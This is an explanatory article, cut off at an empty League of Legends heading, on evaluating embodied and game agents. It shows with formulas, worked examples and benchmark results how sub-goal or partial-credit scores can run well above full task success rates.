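# Evaluating embodied and game agents on open-ended goals: why sub-goal success can overstate competence

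## What does it mean to test an agent on an open-ended goal?

An embodied agent perceives and acts through a body, which can be a physical robot, a simulated household robot, or a character in a video game. Researchers test these agents by giving them a task, such as putting a hot slice of potato on a counter or building a house in Minecraft, and checking what they got done. Many of these goals are long or loosely specified, and agents seldom finish them, so evaluators often also count the intermediate steps they reached. An agent can do well on that count while finishing very little. Whether the count is evidence of competence depends partly on how the test defines an attempt, a goal and a step.

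### Agents, episodes and goals

Some definitions of embodiment are broader than others. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) covers any AI system, including wearable devices, that has a visual, virtual or physical form and perceives and acts in its surroundings. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) puts more emphasis on action, requiring the agent to change the state of its environment and learn from the consequences. The agent SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, plays games by receiving video frames and returning key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal record of where things are, so to chop down a tree it has to find one in the picture, walk over to it and press the right button.

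An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state until a stopping rule ends it. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of chores in simulated homes, ends an episode when the agent chooses a Stop action, passes 1,000 steps, or has more than ten failed actions, such as walking into a wall. Episodes also differ in horizon, the number of successful steps or skills that the task needs. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teams of one to three simulated robots, measures horizon by counting the skills (take, put, press, clean) in an expert's solution. Its shortest tasks need 10 to 15 skills and its longest need 66 to 90.

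A goal is open-ended when an agent can meet it in many ways, when it has no single agreed end state, or when the agent picks it as it goes along. The usual contrast is with a fixed-task benchmark, whose designers specify each task's start, goal and success check in advance. The two can overlap. For example, an agent can "obtain a diamond" in Minecraft in many ways, but a program can still check for success by looking in the player's inventory.

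A sub-goal is a separately checked requirement or intermediate step of a larger goal. It is often written as a goal predicate, a statement about the world that a program can check, such as "the cabinet is closed". Some sub-goals are steps toward the end state, such as making a wooden pickaxe on the way to getting a diamond, and it doesn't matter if the pickaxe breaks afterwards. Others, such as closing the cabinet, are part of the end state. Still others only require the agent to preserve something. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a benchmark built on the battle game League of Legends, some sub-goals are to stay alive or to leave an ability unlearned.

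### Three designs

Researchers often test agents in Minecraft because the game has no fixed storyline and no score to maximise. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divided the game's possible tasks into two groups, and much of the field still uses that division.

Fan and colleagues' 1,581 programmatic tasks have one final check each. Each task has a goal in English, some optional hints, the initial conditions (terrain, weather, what the player is carrying) and a success function, which takes the current state of the world and returns 1 or 0. The goals cover surviving for a set number of days, harvesting materials (such as "Obtain 1 diamond"), crafting tools and fighting monsters. The SIMA Team later used 50 of these tasks to test SIMA 2 in a game outside its training environments. Such checks are easy to run and leave little room for dispute, but Fan and colleagues concede that they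 restrict the tasks, which tend to be narrower and less open-ended than what people do in the game. The checks also give very little information about failures. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) points out, for agents that operate websites, that a yes-or-no result cannot separate a run that got nowhere from one that met most of the requirements.

The second design splits a long goal into sub-goals and checks each one. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) divides the diamond task into ten milestones: a log, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and the diamond. It uses 24 milestones for killing the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game's main progression. An agent that makes the iron pickaxe but never finds a diamond earns nine of the ten milestones,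 while MineDojo's success function gives it 0.

The choice of milestones is partly arbitrary. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 20 sub-goals in the same diamond task. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice somewhat less arbitrary by building each task as a graph. Each node is a small task with its own rule-based check, such as whether the agent holds an item or has entered a given area. An arrow from one node to another means that the first must be completed before the second. The written instruction omits some of the nodes, so an agent told to mine a certain block may have to work out for itself that it first needs a tool.

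MineDojo's other group, the 1,560 creative tasks, follows the third design, in which someone must judge the result. Each task has a goal, hints and initial conditions, but no success function. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 of them by hand, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated the remaining 302 with the language model GPT-3. One is "build an epic modern house with two floors and a swimming pool". A programmer could write a predicate for the presence of water, and perhaps for two floors. "Epic", "modern" and "house" are harder to define, because a hollow cube of dirt with water on the roof might pass every predicate that anyone thought to write. A human, or a model trained to stand in for one, must therefore judge the result, and the value of the evaluation depends on how good that judge is.

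Zheng and colleagues found problems with the creative list. Two entries both amounted to building a portal to the Nether, the game's underworld. Another, "design and build a transportation system for your city", would be extremely hard for a human player. Only the programmatic tasks came with a setup that a researcher could run. Their own collection has 3,452 short "atomic" tasks, which a tester can join with "and", "or" and "then" into longer ones. A vision-language model uses frames from the episode to grade it on several dimensions. One of these, "task progress", runs from 0 to 1 in five levels. Zheng and colleagues say it rewards the process and describe it as a counterpart to the yes-or-no success rate. Judged tests can therefore give partial credit too. Bernat and colleagues combine the designs in a single benchmark, using predicates to check robot actions and a language model to grade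 the robots' free-form answers to questions.

### From a few standard tasks to hundreds

For some years, researchers mostly tested Minecraft agents on a few standard tasks, often different ones for each agent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) responded in *OpenHA* with a suite of more than 800 tasks, each designed and verified by hand. The three groups of tasks are moving around and handling objects in the 3D world, using the game's menus (crafting, smelting), and combat. Agents attempt each task at least three times, always starting in a world they did not see in training.

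When Wang and colleagues reran older agents on this suite, the agents scored well below their published results. STEVE-1, which follows text instructions, averaged 8.0% on the first group of tasks. The researchers attribute the drop to developers having trained and tested such agents on a narrow set of tasks. The agents could get wool from a sheep but had almost no success at fishing. A high score on a single task can be misleading. SkillHA, a new agent in the same study, uses a large model to issue short commands such as "chop down trees" for a smaller network to carry out. It succeeded 95% of the time at chopping down trees but averaged 11.3% over all the tasks in the first group.

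A wide suite helps stop developers from generalising from the task that an agent happens to be good at. It does less to stop them from overstating how well the agent can combine skills. Most of these tasks are single skills or short sequences, and an agent might manage many of them separately without being able to combine them.

### Two scores for one episode

Once a task is divided into sub-goals, an evaluator can report two numbers. The full success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent meets every requirement of the task. The sub-goal score is the share of a task's sub-goals that the agent meets, averaged over tasks or episodes.

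Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, give a convenient example from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of about a thousand household activities in simulation. (VLAs are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.) The task is to rearrange the kitchen, and it has four goal predicates. Three appliances must each be in the cabinet, and the cabinet must be closed. The benchmark's sub-goal score, the Q-score, is

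$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where $N$ is the number of predicates and $g_i$ is 1 if predicate $i$ is true at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise. A robot that puts all three appliances away and leaves the door open gets $Q = 3/4 = 0.75$. On full success it gets zero. Neither number is a mistake. One measures how much of the required end state is in place, the other whether all of it is.

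This formula scores only the final state. In the episode that Rasouli and colleagues illustrate, the robot also dropped the mixer on its way to the cabinet but still earned a quarter of a point for it. By contrast, *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of video-game tasks, records the furthest progress that an agent reached within its step budget. If a robot closes the cabinet and then pulls it open again, it loses the credit for the door under the Q-score but would keep it under a furthest-point rule. Sub-goal scores from different benchmarks may therefore measure different things, even when both run from 0 to 1.

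Reporting both numbers goes back at least to ALFRED, which appeared as a preprint in December 2019 and at a conference in 2020. Shridhar and colleagues called them task success and goal-condition success. Their example is the instruction "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", which has four conditions: a potato is in slices, a slice is hot, a slice is on a counter, and the hot slice and the slice on the counter are the same one. An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four and scores 50%. An agent that heats one slice but puts a different one on the counter would score 100% without the last condition, and still scores 75% with it.

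The best baseline model finished 4.0% of test tasks in rooms it had seen in training and met 9.4% of the goal conditions there. In unfamiliar rooms, the models finished at most 0.5% of tasks and met about 7% of conditions. Five human participants, who worked through 100 of the instructions with a keyboard and mouse, finished 91.0% of tasks and met 94.5% of conditions. The choice of measure therefore matters mainly for agents that are still bad at the tasks, and for them it is tempting to lead with the higher number. Rasouli and colleagues say they use the Q-score as their base metric because success rates on BEHAVIOR-1K are so low.

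ALFRED agents improved quickly. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports that the best agent at the time finished 40% of tasks in familiar rooms and 36% in new ones. Partial scores are no longer needed to show that agents can make any progress, but they are still used. *Mastering PokeGym* (2026) lists two metrics for its ALFRED experiments, and both give partial credit: goal-condition success and a version of it that penalises long action sequences.

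### What the sub-goal score is supposed to show

An agent can meet many sub-goals without being able to pursue the overall goal. In one class of *LOLPlay* tasks, agents met 55.5% of sub-goals but completed 23.5% of tasks. Someone who reads that an agent scored 0.75 on sub-goals will probably conclude that it is most of the way to being able to do the job. The score is evidence of some competence, since an agent that has made an iron pickaxe from nothing has carried out a long chain of dependent steps and should be rated above one that stood still. But pursuing the overall goal also requires several abilities that no single sub-goal tests.

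A model can do well on the separate steps of a task and still fail to combine them. Shridhar and colleagues replayed an expert's demonstration up to some point in a task, then handed control to the model and checked whether it could do the next step, such as going to the microwave, heating the object or putting it down. In familiar rooms the model averaged 68% on these steps, even after a deduction for wasted actions. On whole tasks in the same set of rooms, the best version managed 3.7%. Part of the difference is that the expert had always left the model in a good position to start from, whereas in a real episode the model has to start from wherever its own last step left it.

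An agent also has to keep earlier results intact. Household actions are often irreversible. Shridhar and colleagues mention an agent that is supposed to clean an apple and put it in the refrigerator, but slices the only apple in the kitchen. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* accounts for lost progress by measuring the share of sub-goals verified after each step. This share can fall, for instance when an agent overwrites a form field it had already filled in correctly, whereas a score based on the furthest point reached would not change.

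Testing an agent on an open-ended goal also means testing whether it recovers from errors. Bernat and colleagues do this by running the same task with and without scheduled faults, such as a failed grasp or a detector that misses an object on the table. A competent agent notices and tries again. The strongest models they tested failed a substantial fraction of the episodes without faults, and faults and mid-task changes of instruction lowered their success further. Zheng and colleagues grade error recognition as a separate dimension and list it among the weak points of the Minecraft agents they tested.

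Finally, the agent has to know when to stop. In ALFRED, stopping is an action the model must choose. If it stops too soon, some requirements remain unmet, and if it continues too long, it may undo its work. The WebArena-Lite audit has a separate category for runs in which the agent met every requirement but still failed, because it changed the finished state or never gave the required final answer.

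A lapse in any of these could leave the cabinet open, and the Q-score would be 0.75 in every case. The robot may never have planned to close the door, or it may have pushed at the door, missed, and not noticed. It may also have closed the door and then knocked it open, or stopped because it thought the job was finished.

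## Why can a sub-goal score be high when few goals are finished?

The two scores treat a partly finished episode differently. Suppose an evaluator runs $M$ episodes, and episode $i$ has $n_i$ sub-goals. Let $g_{ij}$ be 1 if the agent meets sub-goal $j$ in episode $i$, and 0 otherwise. The sub-goal score $Q$ and the full success rate $F$ are

$$Q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} g_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} g_{ij}$$

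The product in $F$ equals 1 only if the agent meets every sub-goal in the episode. *RoboMemArena* (2026), a robot-memory benchmark whose tasks have three to nine checked stages, reports both quantities this way.

If both scores use the same checks, $Q$ can never be lower than $F$. A finished episode adds 1 to both sums, while an unfinished one adds 0 to the sum for $F$ and at least 0 but less than 1 to the sum for $Q$. The scores are equal only if the agent meets either all or none of the sub-goals in each episode. $Q$ could be lower than $F$ if the final goal had a separate check. For example, a Minecraft player can find a diamond in a village chest without making any of the pickaxes, so a separate check for the diamond could record a success where most of the milestones are missing.

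### How failures coincide

If an agent meets each of a task's five sub-goals in 80% of episodes, its sub-goal score is 80%. If the sub-goals are also independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the agent completes all five in only about 33% of episodes ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

If sub-goal failures are not independent, $F$ could be very different. Suppose an agent misses each of the five sub-goals twice in ten episodes, so $Q$ is 80%. If it misses all five in the same two episodes, it finishes the other eight, and $F$ is also 80%. If it misses the first sub-goal in episodes 1 and 2, the second in episodes 3 and 4, and so on, every episode contains one failure and $F$ is 0%.

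These are the extremes. Let $p_j$ be the share of episodes in which the agent meets sub-goal $j$. The agent cannot finish more episodes than those in which it meets its least reliable sub-goal, which gives an upper bound. For the lower bound, count the episodes that failures spoil. Sub-goal $j$ spoils a share $1-p_j$ of them, and the total is largest when no two failures fall in the same episode, so that the shares simply add up. Therefore

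$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_{j}(1-p_j)\Bigr)\;\le\; F\;\le\;\min_j p_j$$

Mathematicians call these bounds the Fréchet inequalities. If five sub-goals each have a success rate of 0.8, their failure rates add up to 1, so the lower bound on the share of goals finished is 0.

If every task has $n$ sub-goals, a sub-goal score of $Q$ implies only that the share of tasks finished, $F$, lies between $\max(0,\,1-n(1-Q))$ and $Q$. The lower bound stays at zero until $Q$ exceeds $1-1/n$, which is 80% for five sub-goals and 90% for ten. An agent with ten sub-goals per task could therefore score 90% without finishing any task.

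*Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (2026) proves bounds on the completion rate in its robot trials. The robot can earn up to one point for each of four objects and a fifth point for completing the whole task, and its score $S$ is the total divided by five. If the mean score is $\overline{S}$, the completion rate lies between $\max(0,\,5\overline{S}-4)$ and $\overline{S}$. A robot that lifts all four objects but places none of them correctly scores 0.64. The mean score does not determine the completion rate, so the evaluator has to record separately whether each episode was complete.

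The success rate expected if abilities were independent is still a useful baseline. *Mind2Act World* (2026) has "Mind" tasks, "Act" tasks and tasks that combine both. It compares an agent's success rate on the combined tasks with the product of its success rates on the two separate kinds of task. A combined rate well below that product would suggest that combining the abilities causes additional failures.

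### When one failure ends the attempt

The agent in these examples could carry on after missing a sub-goal, but in many tasks it cannot. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes an agent built to find diamonds in Minecraft, gives the example that a player cannot dig cobblestone before making a wooden pickaxe.

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent succeeds at each with probability $p$ if it gets that far, and the first failure ends the attempt. To complete step $k$, the agent must succeed $k$ times in a row, which has probability $p^k$. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of completed steps, and dividing by $n$ gives the expected fraction:

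$$Q = \frac{p+p^2+\dots+p^n}{n} = \frac{p\,(1-p^n)}{n\,(1-p)}, \qquad F = p^n$$

For $p=0.8$ and $n=5$, the terms are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512, 0.410 and 0.328. They add up to 2.69, so the sub-goal score is 54%, while the full success rate is 33%.

The full success rate is the same as for five independent sub-goals, but the sub-goal score falls from 80% to 54% because a failure at step two now also prevents the agent from completing steps three to five. Equally reliable agents could therefore score 80% on one benchmark and 54% on another, only because the first lets the agent continue after a mistake.

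The chain's score is lower, but on a long task it can still be far above the full success rate. This agent completes fewer than $p/(1-p) = 4$ steps on average, however many steps the task has. With twenty steps, its sub-goal score is 20% and its full success rate is 1.2%.

### One score, two agents

An agent that finishes half of its tasks and makes no progress on the others has a sub-goal score of 50%. An agent that completes half of the sub-goals in every task has the same score, although it never finishes a task. Most people who want their kitchen tidied would prefer the agent that sometimes tidies it. To improve, the first agent has to learn the tasks it cannot start, while the second has to learn to finish the tasks it starts.

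Readers can tell these agents apart if an evaluator reports both $Q$ and $F$. The average progress in unfinished episodes is $(Q-F)/(1-F)$, which is 0 for the agent that finishes half its tasks and 50% for the one that half-finishes them all. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), an agent has a Q-score of 0.8375 on a BEHAVIOR food-storage task but finishes only one attempt in ten, so it satisfied about 82% of the predicates on average in its nine failures. The agent in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) has a Q-score of 0.446 and a success rate of 27.3% across the benchmark, so it averaged only about 24% progress in its failures.

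Another option is to add a bonus for finishing. *ProCredit* (2026), a paper on training agents with reinforcement learning, proves that with its bonus every successful attempt at a task scores higher than every failed one. But an agent that finishes more often can still have a lower average score. Suppose agents earn one point for finishing, plus the fraction of the task they completed. An agent that finishes 30% of the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.6 points, while one that never finishes but always gets 70% of the way averages 0.7. *ProCredit* acknowledges this trade-off for tasks the agent cannot solve, and describes it as the purpose of scoring partial completion.

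### Who writes the list

The score also depends on how the task's author divides the task into sub-goals. Suppose a task has two sub-goals, and the agent always meets the first, "fetch the cup", but can never meet the second. It scores 50%. If the author replaces "fetch the cup" with "reach the cup", "grasp the cup" and "lift the cup", the agent meets three sub-goals out of four and scores 75%. If the author instead splits the impossible sub-goal into three impossible parts, the agent scores 25%. The agent behaves identically in all three cases and never finishes the task.

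Splitting a job into two sub-goals makes sense in a test of whether robots resume interrupted work, but it also raises the score of a robot that fails to do so. Bernat and colleagues sometimes interrupt a robot during job X, tell it to do job Y, and expect it to return to X afterwards. They count X as two sub-goals, one for the state the robot must reach before the interruption and one for the rest of the job. A robot that does the first part of X, then does Y and never goes back, meets two of three sub-goals. If X were a single sub-goal, the robot would meet only one of two.

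Grouping has a similar effect. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that gather and present information from the web, groups its evaluation steps into checkpoints and calculates four scores from them. Suppose a task has a checkpoint with eight steps, all correct, and another with two steps, one of them correct. The results would be:

- 0% for full success
- 50% for the share of checkpoints that are entirely correct
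- 75% for the average fraction correct within each checkpoint
- 90% for the share of all steps that are correct

The benchmark lists these scores from strictest to loosest, but the last score can be lower than the one before it. If the agent gets four of the eight steps right in the large checkpoint and both steps right in the small one, the second-to-last score is 75% and the last is 60%.

Weighting sub-tasks can limit how much the score changes when one is split into smaller parts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), each sub-task has a weight for how critical it is, and the weights add up to 1. Someone has to decide how much weight "fetch the cup" gets. But if a task's author then splits it into three sub-tasks and divides that weight among them, an agent that always fetches the cup will score the same as before.

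### Averaging per task or pooling the checks

$Q$ is the average of the fractions calculated for each episode. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026) uses this method so that tasks with more predicates do not automatically get more weight, and Bernat and colleagues also use it. *VABench* (2026), a test of spatial skills in robots, instead pools all its checkpoints and reports the share that the agent passed.

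Per-task averaging and pooling can give very different scores. Suppose an agent meets both sub-goals of a short task and none of the 18 sub-goals of a long one. The per-task average is 50%, but the pooled score is 2 out of 20, or 10%. If the agent instead meets all the sub-goals of the long task and neither of the short task's, the per-task average is still 50%, but the pooled score is 90%. Per-task averaging gives each sub-goal in the short task nine times the weight of one in the long task, while pooling weights all sub-goals equally, so the long task accounts for most of the score.

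Pooling also breaks the rule that the sub-goal score cannot be lower than the full success rate. In the first case, the agent finished one of its two tasks, so $F$ is 50%, but the pooled score is 10%.

Evaluators face the same choice with success rates when they run some tasks more often than others. *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals* mentions SimplerEnv, a robot benchmark whose official settings prescribe a different number of episodes for different tasks. Its overall success rate weights each task by its number of episodes, so it can differ from the plain average of the tasks' success rates.

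### Rewards that rise along the chain

Counting every step equally gives too much credit for easy ones, so the MineRL Diamond competitions (2019 to 2021) made later steps worth more. Each agent started at a random place in a new Minecraft world with an empty inventory and had to obtain a diamond. It earned points the first time it obtained each item on the way, and the points roughly doubled from one item to the next (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020, *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*). A log was worth 1, a wooden pickaxe 8, an iron pickaxe 256 and the diamond 1,024. An agent's score was its average total per episode.

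Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, say the points were meant to favour agents that came closer to a diamond over agents that reliably obtained the early items. The points achieve this. An agent that makes a wooden pickaxe in every episode and then stops earns 19 points. An agent that reaches the iron pickaxe once in twenty episodes, and otherwise does nothing, averages 27. If the twelve items had equal weights, the two agents would score 42% and 5%.

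The 2020 results come from *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021). The organisers later disqualified that year's winner, cit-ec.de, for breaking the rules, which left HelloWorld with the highest score.

| Competition | First place | Score | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CDS | 61.61 | None |
| 2020 | cit-ec.de (later disqualified) | 72.51 | None |
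| 2020, after disqualification | HelloWorld | 39.55 | None |
| 2021, research track | X3 | 76.97 | None |
| 2021, intro track | WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 21 in 100 episodes |

The much higher score in the last row is largely due to the intro track's looser rules. The research track banned hand-written behaviour and limited training to eight million steps in the game. Teams in the intro track could use almost any method, and WinOrGoHome trained on about 2.5 billion frames.

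Even with rising rewards, two agents that perform very differently can get nearly the same score. All twelve items together are worth 1,571 points, so an agent that found a diamond in one episode out of twenty and did nothing in the others would average 78.55. X3 scored almost the same in the research track, where nobody found a diamond. Even for WinOrGoHome, diamonds contributed only 215 of the 646 points. An agent that always made the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond would score 547, more than the 524 for an agent that completed the whole chain in a third of its episodes and got nothing in the rest.

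A follow-up contest in 2022 added 2,048 points for making a diamond shovel and scored each agent by its best result from 20 episodes. An agent that made the shovel once would therefore have scored the same as one that made it every time. According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), the organisers used the best result because they wanted to introduce newcomers to the software rather than attract serious competition.

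### Crafter's geometric mean

The MineRL organisers had to decide in advance how much each item was worth. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, avoided this by letting the weight of each step depend on how often the agent managed it. His benchmark, Crafter, is a simplified two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as collecting wood, defeating a zombie and finding a diamond. If $s_i$ is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement $i$, the score is

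$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1$$

This is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate and subtracted at the end. Without that adjustment, a single achievement at 0% would reduce the whole score to zero. Because of the logarithm, an improvement counts for more when the rate is low. Hafner considers it real progress if an agent that never found diamonds starts to find them in 1% of episodes, but not if its rate for collecting wood rises from 90% to 95%. In the formula, the diamond improvement adds about thirteen times as much to the sum as the wood improvement.

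The change can reverse a ranking. Rainbow and PPO are two standard learning algorithms that Hafner tested. The ordinary average of their 22 success rates is 23.5% for Rainbow and 21.1% for PPO, but PPO leads on Crafter's score, 4.6% to 4.3%. Rainbow was better at some easier achievements, such as collecting saplings, while PPO occasionally reached harder ones, such as collecting coal.

Using a geometric mean does not prevent the score from rising when a designer splits an easy achievement into several. With one achievement at 100% and one at 0%, the formula gives 9%. If the designer splits the easy achievement into three, each at 100%, it gives 31%. The ordinary average would rise from 50% to 75%, a much smaller relative increase.

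The score also doesn't measure completion, because it uses each achievement's success rate separately and ignores whether the successes fall in the same episodes. Hafner recorded 100 episodes by five human experts, who scored 50.5% but unlocked all 22 achievements in only five episodes. The least common achievement, eating a plant the player had grown, occurred in 8% of episodes, so at most 8% could have included all 22, and the experts came fairly close to that limit. If the achievements had been independent, the same rates would give about one complete episode in two million. The experts' successes coincided far more often than that, probably because many achievements depend on the same tools and because a player who survives longer has time for more of them.

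### CALVIN's average chain length

CALVIN (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm works at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, lights and coloured blocks. It has 1,000 chains of five short tasks, such as opening the drawer and then pushing a block into it. The robot receives the next instruction only after completing the current task, so the first failure ends the chain. The original results gave the share of chains in which the robot completed at least one, two, three, four and five tasks. *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Mees, Hermann and Burgard, 2022) added the average number of consecutive tasks completed. This average equals the sum of the five shares, and dividing it by five gives the sub-goal score.

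The agent HULC performs much like the worked example with $p=0.8$. When trained and tested in a single environment, it completed at least one task in 82.7% of chains, at least two in 64.9%, three in 50.4%, four in 38.5% and all five in 28.3%. It completed an average of 2.64 of the five tasks, or 53%, compared with 54% in the example. It finished all five less often than in the example (33%) because its success rate per task fell from 83% on the first task to 74% on the fifth.

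The original baseline was much worse at combining tasks. It succeeded on 53.9% of single tasks, which would imply about 4.5% for five in a row if the tasks were independent, but it completed five in a row only 0.08% of the time. After completing a first task, it completed the second only about a quarter of the time. The single tasks started from a state in a demonstration, as in ALFRED's test of separate steps, but later tasks in a chain did not have this advantage. Mees and colleagues also found that performance depended heavily on the robot's initial position.

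Average length avoids one problem with sub-goal scores, because an agent that fails the first task gets no credit for easier ones later. The score therefore depends on task order. A robot that cannot open the drawer scores zero on a chain that begins with that task, even if it could do the other four. Average length is also a weak test of planning, because the benchmark supplies each instruction in turn.

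CALVIN is still used, for example in *Variational Cognitive Memory Abstraction for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), although agents are now close to its limit. *GR-2* (2024) reports an average length of 4.64. *Chain of World* (2026) reports 4.473 on the same data split and 4.211 when the robot has not trained in the test environment. *Long-VLA* (2025) extends the chains to ten tasks to make the test harder.

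Even an average close to the maximum of five tasks is consistent with a wide range of completion rates. A robot that fails a chain completes at most four of its tasks, so an average length $L$ means that the fraction of chains it finished is between $L-4$ and $L/5$. For 4.64, that is between 64% and 93%. *GR-2* also reports the share of chains that reached each length, and the share that reached five is the full success rate.

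## How far apart are the two scores in recent agents?

On three benchmarks with results from 2026, the strongest agents' sub-goal scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their full success rates. For individual groups of tasks, the gap ranged from less than one point to more than thirty.

### The BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly contest in the BEHAVIOR-1K household simulator. Entrants control a simulated Galaxea R1Pro, a robot with a base that moves in any direction, a torso that bends and two arms with grippers. It has one camera on its head and one on each wrist. The first contest, in 2025, had 50 tasks. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) doubled this to 100 and gave entrants 20,000 recordings of people doing the tasks by remote control. The tasks range from turning on a radio to making a pizza.

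Each task's time limit is a multiple of the average time the human demonstrators took. The robot had twice that average in 2025 and one and a half times in 2026, when the limit for the average task was a little under nine minutes.

The organisers of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge give each episode a Q-score, which awards partial credit for the goal predicates the robot satisfies. If a goal allows several end states, they count the predicates of the one the robot came closest to completing. They average the Q-scores over each task's episodes, then over tasks, and rank teams by the result. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, they say partial credit makes the Q-score a smoother and more reliable way to compare robots than a yes-or-no success rate.

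In 2025, the choice of score affected the ranking on the public set but not the order of the top five teams on the held-out test. The Robot Learning Collective won the held-out test, whose starting arrangements the entrants had not seen, with a Q-score of 0.260 and a full success rate of 12.4%. On the public set, which teams could use to test themselves, it again had the highest Q-score but finished only 11.2% of episodes. The next three teams finished 14.4%, 14.0% and 12.8%, so it would have come fourth if the organisers had ranked the public results by full success.

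These differences are small. The gap between 11.2% and 14.4% is 16 episodes out of 500. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) also note in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that Comet, which scored 14.4%, had not completed its public evaluation when it submitted. But the reversal also holds for the other two teams.

He et al., who came second in 2026 as team IF1001, list that year's official top six. The table below compares those six with the top four from 2025, using held-out results for both years. The last column, calculated from the two scores, shows the average share of the goal that the robot completed in episodes it did not finish.

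| Year | Team | Q-score | Full success | Gap (points) | Progress in failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Robot Learning Collective | 0.260 | 12.4% | 14 | 16% |
| 2025 | Comet | 0.251 | 11.4% | 14 | 16% |
| 2025 | SimpleAI Robot | 0.159 | 10.8% | 5 | 6% |
| 2025 | The North Star | 0.120 | 7.6% | 4 | 5% |
| 2026 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% | 20 | 39% |
| 2026 | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% | 20 | 35% |
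| 2026 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% | 20 | 33% |
| 2026 | Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% | 18 | 26% |
| 2026 | Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% | 19 | 27% |
| 2026 | XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% | 20 | 27% |

The winning full success rate almost quadrupled in a year. The gap between the winner's two scores grew from 14 points to 20, but the ratio of the Q-score to the full success rate fell from 2.1 to 1.4, so whether the scores moved closer together depends on the measure. The 2026 robots failed less often and got much further when they did fail.

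The comparison between years is rough, because the 2026 contest had 50 new tasks and a tighter time limit. But the new tasks don't seem to account for the wider gap. In public tests on the original 50 tasks, He et al. report a Q-score of 0.588 and a full success rate of 38.1%, a gap of 21 points.

Comet and SimpleAI Robot, the second and third teams of 2025, were practically tied on full success, finishing 57 and 54 of 500 episodes. But Comet's robot got nearly three times as far in the episodes it failed, and only the Q-score reflects this.

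### Tasks with the same Q-score

A benchmark-wide average also hides large differences between tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, which describes the system that came fourth in 2026, gives public-set results for each of the 100 tasks, with ten episodes per task. Six tasks have a Q-score of 0.700:

| Task | Finished, out of 10 | Progress in failed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying the bathroom | 2 | 63% |
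| Organising art supplies | 3 | 57% |
| Boxing food after dinner | 5 | 40% |
| Cooking a frozen pie | 7 | 0% |
| Spraying fruit trees | 7 | 0% |
| Scrubbing the bathroom floor | 7 | 0% |

The robot either cooked the pie or scored zero. In the bathroom, it usually did more than half of the tidying but did not finish. Two tasks with the same Q-score of 0.650 show an even greater contrast. The robot washed a baseball cap in six of ten episodes but never finished assembling gift baskets.

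Ten episodes are a small sample. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RoboLab* that a success rate near 50% over ten trials has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. They recommend at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task.

He and colleagues ran each task 30 times, in three rounds of ten, and found a similar contrast. Their robot turned on the radio in 20 attempts and earned nothing in the other ten, for a Q-score of 0.67. Its Q-score for sorting vegetables was higher, at 0.71, even though it finished that task only once in 30 attempts.

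A high Q-score usually goes with frequent completion. In the fourth-placed system's public results, 34 tasks have a Q-score of at least 0.8, and the robot finished 29 of them more than 40% of the time. The other five include collecting aluminium cans and turning off the lights before bed, each of which it finished in three of ten episodes. Across the benchmark, it finished 88 tasks at least once but only 11 every time.

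The two scores can also disagree about which version of a system is better. He et al. compared ways of timing the robot's movements. One had a Q-score of 0.575 and finished 35.9% of episodes, while another had a lower Q-score of 0.557 but finished 36.3%. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports a similar disagreement for a program that chooses the robot's next subtask. Letting the program change the order of subtasks raised full success from 25.0% to 27.5% but lowered the Q-score from 0.412 to 0.379. These differences may be due to chance, since the rise in full success amounts to three extra completions in 120 episodes. But developers often choose between versions based on differences this small, and here their choice would depend on which score they used.

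### League of Legends

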